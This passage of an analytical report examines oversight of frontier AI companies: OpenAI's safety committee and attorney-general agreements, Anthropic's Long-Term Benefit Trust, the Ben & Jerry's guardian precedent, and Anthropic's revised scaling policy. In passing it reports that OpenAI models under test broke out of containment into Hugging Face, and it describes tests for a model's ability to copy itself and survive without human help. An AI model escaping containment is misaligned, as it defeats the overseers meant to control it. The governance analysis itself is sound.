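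By the time the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the two attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But the directors, who could presumably have rewritten the committee's authority on their own before the agreements, would now have to warn the attorneys general first and risk a lawsuit. Schelling listed a contract with a third party among the ways to bind oneself, and these agreements bind OpenAI to respect its own committee's authority.

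### What the agreements grant

A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company and the nonprofit to sign a contract that gives the safety committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company therefore cannot overcome a veto by showing that the model passed its tests.

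Another clause requires the company's directors, on safety and security, to consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a month's delay would cost $1 billion in sales and slightly reduce the chance of a serious cyberattack. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the lower risk and decide to release, but OpenAI's directors may not count the loss to shareholders. A director who wanted to release could still argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for research, and the clause doesn't obviously rule that argument out.

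This is harder to police because the formal mission statement no longer includes the word "safely", which earlier versions did. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told Fortune (2026) that without any explicit mention of safety it "will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles that covers long-term safety. That requirement helps a little, but it is weaker than a purpose written into the company's certificate of incorporation.

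The nonprofit board, now the board of the OpenAI Foundation, stands behind the committee. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and former OpenAI staff who had campaigned against the original plan, says that this takes a two-thirds vote and that other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

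The nonprofit owned about 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carries one vote, about 90% of the shares held by others would have to back a removal that the nonprofit opposed. If new share issues reduced the nonprofit to 15%, that share would fall to about 78%. The nonprofit would choose the replacements in either case. Investors could therefore punish one or two directors for supporting a veto, but would find it hard to take over the board this way.

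The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit board and not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the company's directors. This addresses part of the problem McCauley described at the trial, which was that the directors depended on a chief executive they didn't trust. It doesn't help if management also withholds information from the company's board.

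### What the attorneys general can do

California's rights mostly concern OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company or in the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Material changes to the safety committee's authority also require advance notice, but with no set number of days. The attorney general can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to study the transactions that need 21 days' notice. Members of one of the nonprofit board's committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff four times a year. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

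No clause lets an attorney general stop a model, and none specifically requires OpenAI to report that the committee has demanded a delay or that a release went ahead over a member's objection. Either might come up at the regular meetings if somebody asks.

Not For Private Gain argues that if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release, the attorneys general could in principle use their general power to make charity directors do their duty. But they would probably have to prove why the committee allowed the release, and the committee's proceedings are confidential. The group therefore wants the attorneys general to demand written records, made at the time, of important decisions. The threat of a lawsuit is more likely to protect the committee's existence than to improve its individual decisions.

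The attorneys general also gave up some leverage when they let the restructuring go ahead, because OpenAI had needed their cooperation to raise capital on the terms it wanted. California has since opened an investigation into the security incident of summer 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website. Investigating one incident is a smaller step than suing over the committee's powers, but it shows that the attorney general's office is willing to keep scrutinizing OpenAI.

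### "Request" and "require"

In his interview with O'Brien, days after the agreements, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Delaware's announcement describes a power to "require mitigation measures". In the ordinary sense of the words, a company could refuse a request, but not a requirement, without breaking its agreement.

This wording may only reflect a professor's politeness, since superiors often phrase orders as requests and everyone involved understands them. The wording matters less than what happens when the committee says nothing. If a model cannot be released until the committee approves it, a member who asks for another test has already delayed the release, even if she phrases it as a request. If the company may go ahead unless the committee objects, the committee has to notice the danger, agree on it and act before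 launch day.

The phrase "approval right" suggests the first arrangement. TechCrunch likewise reported in September 2026 that the committee had the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. But neither the contract that would settle the point nor the 2024 document it builds on is public.

### The delays

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, but on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in its review of OpenAI's first months under the agreements and treats the testimony as encouraging.

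The delays caused by requests for data are more informative because they suggest that OpenAI brought its models to the committee and waited for an answer, which Microsoft had failed to do with the Deployment Safety Board in India. The delays also resemble the tactic that Aghion and Tirole describe for an uninformed principal, since four part-time directors could hardly test a frontier model themselves but could wait until OpenAI's staff had done so.

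Kolter testified under oath, which gives his account some weight. But he was also a director of an organisation on trial for abandoning its charitable purpose, and evidence that the committee did its job helped the defence. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays could have been anything from a two-day wait for a missing test report to a two-month wait during a race with Google. It is also unclear how many of them came before the 2025 agreements.

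### Nine directors on two boards

When the new structure began, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In *Our structure*, OpenAI says it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. Not For Private Gain considers the overlap one of the main obstacles to independent oversight. It argues that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove directors means nothing, because they would be supervising themselves.

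The two roles don't formally conflict over safety, because the mission-only rule also covers the company's directors. But it is hard for a director to approve a revenue forecast in one meeting and forget it in the next. OpenAI must give these directors yearly training on their separate duties, taught by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Because of the overlap, if the committee blocked a model, some of the company board members deciding whether to fight the block would have just voted for it. Sharing members probably makes the committee less likely to issue a serious veto and the company less likely to resist one. The structure would therefore partly explain the absence of pushback, even if the committee never asked for anything hard for the company to accept.

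The nonprofit also has a financial stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. At the later figure, a halt that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion on paper. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee toward speed. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors for both boards, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

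D'Angelo, who still sits on the committee according to Inside Philanthropy, is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman, so he has seen the consequences a veto can have. He also holds shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites documents from the trial. This does not show that he or anyone else has voted for a release for the wrong reasons, but OpenAI's 2019 voting rule for directors with a financial stake dealt with a similar conflict.

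### Staff and information

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive and no known staff for the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may have meant something narrower, but his answer still fits badly with a structure that is supposed to give the nonprofit final authority.

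The committee may have a remedy that it hasn't used. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the nonprofit board's judgement prevails if they disagree. The memorandum sets no minimum level of staffing, so *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in claiming that it obliges the Foundation to staff the committee properly. But if Kolter's committee wanted ten full-time analysts, the nonprofit board could insist on them. Either the board hasn't done this or it hasn't disclosed it.

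The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on what OpenAI's employees tell it, and 2026 was a turbulent year for the employees who know most about danger. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny any misconduct and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of an employment dispute, but if they are right about the fear, employees are unlikely to bring the committee bad news, and no approval right can fix that.

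Outsiders know little about what reaches the committee. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, after earlier failures to contain them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about those earlier failures, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions to continue testing. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation that followed. By mid-September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, according to TechCrunch.

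The committee's clearest power is to halt releases, but the models did the damage before OpenAI had released them. Its approval right may reach further, since the memorandum refers to processes for "model development and deployment". How much further depends on what counts as "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. The memorandum is nearly circular on this point, because it gives the committee power over safety and security matters, and those matters include whatever the committee decides. Critics would like to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the committee's power would cover a choice to train a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to monitor, because engineers could reasonably call that a decision about efficiency.

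OpenAI's written procedures are also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework still describes the old corporate structure and omits the committee's power to require a halt. An employee who followed the policy exactly might not learn that the committee could stop the release of a model that had met the policy's standards.

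### The second director and the first annual report

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit board. Not For Private Gain complained in its September review that OpenAI had not yet done so. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets the requirement, and nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit on both boards.

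On joining, Christiano wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level, as TechCrunch reported. He will probably be readier than most directors to vote for a halt. His reputation doesn't depend on OpenAI, so his resignation would hurt the company, which gives him some leverage even when he loses a vote. But he has only one vote on a committee that had four members in late 2025. If all of them have stayed, three of its five members still sit on the company's board.

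The company must also publish a report "at least annually" on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first one around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and asked OpenAI to use it to explain when and why the committee had delayed models. No report seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late, but the public still lacks the report that was meant to let it judge the company.

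### How much the quiet delays prove

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a co-author of both Not For Private Gain reviews, told O'Brien in 2025 that the commitments could be a really big deal, but could also be "the words on paper and pretty divorced from anything that actually happens". Kolter's testimony that the committee asked for delays and got them rules out the worst case, in which the committee's power exists only on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend counting changed decisions of this kind.

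Two formal requests are a small sample. If OpenAI resisted half of all such requests, the committee would still have a 25% chance of meeting no resistance in two. If OpenAI resisted one in five, the chance would be 64%. The informal delays add some evidence, but each counts for less because a request for more data is the easiest kind for a company to accept.

It is unclear how much OpenAI wanted to release those models on time. A company gives way easily when a delay is short or when its own researchers also have doubts. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a new model over security concerns, but the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes those concerns to the company's researchers and does not mention a veto by the committee. The committee may have played a part privately, but it and management have not openly disagreed in any publicly known episode.

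The available evidence therefore suggests that the committee can delay a release in practice, at least when the delay does the company little harm. It is much weaker evidence that the committee could keep a finished flagship model off the market for months while a competitor sold something similar. The committee would be better protected in such a dispute than the directors were in 2023, because it has a written right to halt the release, a rule against considering shareholders' financial interests, and two attorneys general who could go to court. Employees would also find it easier to accept a delay than the loss of their chief executive. But a long halt could still drive staff and customers to competitors, and the agreements do nothing to prevent that.

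OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the sale. Once the shares are trading, news of a halted model could reduce the company's market value by billions of dollars within hours, and the members who voted for the halt would have to explain it to people who had just bought shares.

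## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Ben & Jerry's precedent

Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and the new shareholders got almost no say in who runs the company. Its seven co-founders control the election of three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders, has the right to choose the other four. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the Trust has no known power to halt a release itself, so it has to rely on the directors it appoints.

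Fried and Reiter call people in this position mission guardians. Investors did not choose them, and they may put a company's social mission above investors' profit. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, Fried and Reiter know of only Ben & Jerry's as a company that gave guardians a mission so sharply at odds with its investors' interests. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's used their power openly in 2021 and lost.

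### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. In 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it under an agreement that gave Ben & Jerry's its own board, with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission and "brand integrity", while Unilever controlled operations and finances. The reasoning was that a parent company answerable to investors would not reliably put the mission first.

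For about two decades Unilever and the directors settled their conflicts in private, so outsiders never learned how much power the directors' veto gave them. In July 2021 the directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. They argued that the licensee's sales conflicted with the social mission and damaged the brand.

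Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, including pension fund holdings that Fortune (2026) values at almost $1 billion. An activist investor intervened at Unilever, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The boycotts can't account for all of that loss, because Unilever's shareholders were also unhappy about its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

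This retaliation mostly hurt Unilever, not the directors who had made the decision. Unilever's investors could not vote those directors out, and the directors presumably lost little when Unilever's shares fell. The pressure therefore did little to deter them, but it gave Unilever a strong reason to reverse their decision.

Unilever also had time to act, because the decision would take effect only when the licence ran out. In 2022, against the directors' wishes and without their consent, it gave the licensee everything it needed to go on selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories Israel controls, in perpetuity. This bypassed the directors, who had tried to stop those sales. The licensee no longer needed Ben & Jerry's consent for each renewal, so the directors lost the power they were trying to use. The directors and Unilever have faced each other in three legal proceedings, one of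 which was still open in May 2026.

In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, so that the directors' decisions could no longer hurt Unilever. Later that year, under its new parent, Ben & Jerry's adopted a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which ended Mittal's time on the board. The directors' right to choose their own successors gave them little protection once someone else could change who was eligible.

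### Guardians who do too much or too little

Most of the scholars Fried and Reiter cite expect guardians to give way to investors, founders and staff, and so to do too little. Gad Weiss, for example, points out that investors who pay in stages can use the next payment to make safety a lower priority. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of such directors "largely symbolic".

Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but they think guardians can also do too much. Guardians have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well, because a company can't tie their pay to benefit to humanity the way it can tie a manager's pay to profit. If investors can't remove them either, they are "agents without principals". They may start fights that more accountable directors would avoid, harming both the investors and the mission, as Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did in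 2023.

Fried and Reiter's evidence is that only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, have had guardians whom investors could not remove, and that both arrangements broke down publicly. Two cases are very few, and one arrangement worked for 20 years before it broke down, as they acknowledge. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts they describe.

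Both predictions can follow from a veto that probably won't hold. In the simple model, a holder who lost 20 by using the veto needed at least a 43% chance of success. If other people bear that loss, she needs only 29%. Guardians who don't bear the losses will therefore use weak vetoes more often and fail more often, as the Ben & Jerry's directors did. Guardians who do bear them may never use the same vetoes, and critics will then say they do too little.

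One remedy is an investor override, which lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians or end their control. It protects investors but makes the guardians less able to pursue the mission. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately install guardians without an override. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good, because competitors without guardians would quickly take over any profitable work those companies gave up.

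### How the Trust works

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a purpose rather than a set of beneficiaries (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Its rules require that the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

The Trust has five seats and had four trustees at the time of the listing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their backgrounds. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

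Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four has made a career in it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Like the part-time members of OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees would probably need Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

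The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that they must give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that stock exchange rules normally require the committee's members to be independent, but that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board. The advance notice gives Amodei a chance to object before the trustees appoint someone, but not a veto.

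The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The Trust's power comes from a special share, Class T, which has no economic value. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the share lets the Trust elect and remove some of the company's directors, and that the number was to grow as time passed and the company raised money. At first the Trust could elect one of five directors, with a planned increase to three. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven.

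The Trust did not always fill those seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reconstructed the board as of early October 2026. The Trust's appointees were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the Trust's three directors could not outvote the other three, and Dario Amodei would usually have settled a split.

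The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain important actions. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares. Presumably the notice is meant to let the Trust act through its directors before it is too late. It is unclear whether Anthropic must also notify the Trust of an ordinary product launch, since offering a model to customers isn't the same as transferring it to another company. A trustee might hear of a launch only from a director or an employee.

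Accounts differ on whether the Trust can block a decision directly. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the Trust could block important decisions under provisions that Anthropic had not disclosed. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed four days later explicitly denied the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees exert influence mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

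The prospectus is the better evidence because a company selling shares can be sued over false statements in it. The *Journal* may also have meant blocking through the board, or something narrower. The pre-listing charter did give the Trust at least one direct veto, since nobody could convert the special share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. That veto protects the Trust but doesn't help it stop a model.

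### The investor override and its secret terms

Anthropic gave its shareholders a way to end or change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The company calls this override a failsafe, while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. They suggest the override may be why Anthropic has so far avoided a crisis like those at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. That is possible, but the Trust gained a majority of the board seats only in 2026, and there is no publicly known dispute in which the override could have restrained the Trust.

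Published accounts agree that the override requires a very large majority but are vague about how large. Anthropic has said that the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Fried and Reiter refer to a "super-majority" and note that the full details are not public. One reported figure is 85% of voting power. loops found no override in the September 2026 charter and so presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

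If the figure of 85% is right, any group with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block an override of the Trust. Investors would have to be nearly unanimous to override it, which is unlikely in an ordinary disagreement about safety but quite possible if the company seemed about to collapse. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, together own about 28% of Anthropic's stock after the listing, but their shares don't normally vote. They could therefore block an override together if the threshold is based on ownership, but would have no part in the decision if it is based on votes.

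Other relevant terms were secret before the listing. A voting agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party, might require the Trust to choose directors in certain ways, and an investors' rights agreement might give investors further powers. Shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can also act to enforce the trust agreement, but the required size and duration are not public. This power is separate from the override, and a hostile group of investors could conceivably use it to challenge how the trustees interpret their purpose.

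### What changed with the listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, set out five classes of shares. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
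| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In a general vote, shareholders elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders' single share therefore decides those elections, no matter how many new Class A shares Anthropic sells. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how that share votes. If they can't form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

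Filling one of the Trust's four seats requires an additional approval, according to Zinner. A dispute over the choice or removal of this designated director can go to a vote of the employees. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

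A dispute over one seat matters because the Trust's majority is only one director. If the founders, with the employees' support, keep someone they like in the designated seat, the Trust's other three directors are outnumbered four to three. So the Trust can be sure of choosing only three directors by itself, the same number as the founders, and the employees may decide who has the majority. It is unclear what share of the employees would have to agree or how quickly they could vote.

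The employee vote could also make a decision by the Trust more secure. OpenAI's staff had no vote on their board's decision in 2023 and could resist it only by threatening to leave. A vote gives Anthropic's employees a less drastic way to object, which Hirschman called voice. If they backed the Trust, its opponents would struggle to claim that the staff were against it, and a mass departure would be less likely. But many employees would gain financially from releasing a successful model, and those who had built it would be voting on their own work.

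The evidence on whether the investor override survived the listing is inconclusive. If loops was right that the override is in the trust agreement, a new company charter would not end it unless the parties also changed that agreement. The prospectus also provides that the Trust's share could cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is consistent with a surviving override, but also with other ways of winding up the Trust.

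If the old override requires 85% of the general vote and the founders' share counts towards it, public investors could hardly use it alone. They would need the founders' votes, and the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes. Anthropic also warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally couldn't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, investors still seemed to be the main check on Anthropic's trustees. Since the listing, the founders and employees look more important. This reduces the risk that shareholders will remove the trustees to protect their profits. But if the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees would have to prevail against the people who run the company.

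### Replacing directors to stop a release

The Trust has no need to intervene if Anthropic's managers limit a release themselves, as they did with Claude Mythos in 2026. Suppose instead that the managers plan to release a model in three weeks, the trustees think it is too dangerous, and the three directors elected by the founders want to go ahead. Suppose also that every board seat is filled and that a simple majority decides. The trustees and the model are invented, but the obstacles follow from the known rules.

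The trustees first have to find out about the release and its risks. If the Trust's notice rights don't cover an ordinary launch, managers could avoid telling them until it was over. The trustees' best source would be the directors the Trust appointed. In October 2026 Narasimhan and Liddell were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, so they were well placed to warn the trustees.

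Then the trustees have to agree among themselves. If removing a director takes a majority, as appointing a trustee does, three votes are needed whether the Trust has five trustees or four. An empty place therefore makes a veto harder to use, because only one trustee can disagree instead of two.

What the Trust does next depends on how its four directors would vote.

| Trust-appointed directors who favour the release | What the Trust has to do | Who else could block it |
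|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because the board can vote 4–3 to stop | Nobody on the board |
| One, not the designated director | Replace that director | Nobody, but the Trust needs a willing successor in time |
| Only the designated director | Replace that director | Whoever must give the additional approval, and possibly the employees |
| All four | Replace all four | The same people, and the Trust also needs four willing successors |

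Removing a director without appointing a successor might not be enough to stop the release. If the Trust dismissed one director who favoured the release and left the seat empty, the remaining six would split three to three. Under the pre-listing charter, Dario Amodei could then have broken the tie in favour of releasing the model. It is unclear whether this rule survived the listing. The Trust would have three weeks to find a qualified successor willing to join the board during a dispute, and in 2026 it left a seat empty for more than four months.

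The new directors would also have to decide for themselves. The Trust can choose a person who seems likely to vote for a halt, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests too. A successor who joined on Monday could reasonably ask for a week to study the test results, and managers could release the model during that week.

Suppose the board votes 4–3 to stop a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such a decision. The board still supervises management and can instruct the chief executive. If he refused, the directors would have to dismiss him or back down. The dispute over one model would then become a dispute over who runs Anthropic, as at OpenAI in 2023. Unlike at OpenAI, Anthropic's founders would keep their 50.1% of the general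 vote even if they lost their jobs.

The founders could not use that vote to remove the Trust's directors, but they could refuse to work with them, appeal to the employees or leave. The founders are well known, and competitors would be eager to hire them and their colleagues. A departing team could not legally take the model with it, but could build another elsewhere.

The directors would also face financial pressure. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing power, fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Zinner. The listing and accompanying private share sale raised about $117 billion, so the company could pay those bills without the revenue from one delayed model. The directors therefore have more time than those of a start-up that depends on its next funding round. But total commitments of roughly $900 billion would make an indefinite halt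 very hard to sustain.

Suppliers such as Google also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing, and Google could still provide another $10 billion. Zinner stresses that having such rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But if a halt hurt the company badly, suppliers would probably be among the first to ask for changes.

The trustees would lose no money, and they choose who serves on the Trust. In this they resemble the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who could start a fight with little personal risk but could not enforce their decision. The trustees are more likely to succeed if they never need to remove anyone. If they choose a director who understands AI safety, that director could demand more tests months before a release, when a delay would still be cheap and the founders and employees would have much less reason to resist.

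## Anthropic's promise to pause and its 2026 revision

For more than two years, Anthropic had a public rule that was supposed to stop a dangerous model without the trustees having to act. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause training or hold back a release whenever its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on what its rivals do. Two months later it kept a finished model, Claude Mythos, off the open market, although the new policy doesn't seem to have required this.

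### How the 2023 promise worked

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it completed half of the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

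Each level required safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. It could deploy the model only after leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying and failing to get serious help from it.

The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic would run them every three months, and also whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that narrowly passed at 99 would be tested again by 396, well below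 600.

If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could resume after writing better tests and updating the policy. Otherwise it had to finish the safeguards first.

The policy didn't name anyone with the final say on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's staff ran the tests and judged whether a warning was a false alarm. A Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, oversaw compliance and reported each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board had to consult the Trust before amending the policy but didn't need its consent. No outside authority had a right to advance notice of amendments, whereas the attorneys general now have a right to advance notice when OpenAI wants to change its safety committee's powers.

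Still, the promise was stricter than a voluntary document needed to be. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to build one. It could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

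### Amendments before the rewrite

The board changed the policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Two months later it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

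None of these changes removed the central promise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

But the thresholds were getting harder to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A rule requiring a pause is hard to use when nobody can confidently say where the threshold is. The company published its rewritten policy two weeks later.

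### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do. Most of the demanding safety standards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
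| When Anthropic must stop | Whenever the safeguards for a model's safety level aren't ready | In two situations that depend on rivals' progress and safety |
| Dangerous models at other companies | No excuse for building one, except in an extreme emergency | May help to justify going ahead |
| Safeguards for future models | Lists of measures for each level | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, mostly as a recommendation to the industry |
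| Who decides | No named person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and the Trust |
| Money | Plan finances so that a pause is affordable | No such clause |
| Public reporting | Test results after release, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review of the company's risk assessment | None required | Required in some cases, otherwise a goal |
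| Amendments | Board approval after consulting the Trust | The same, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer |

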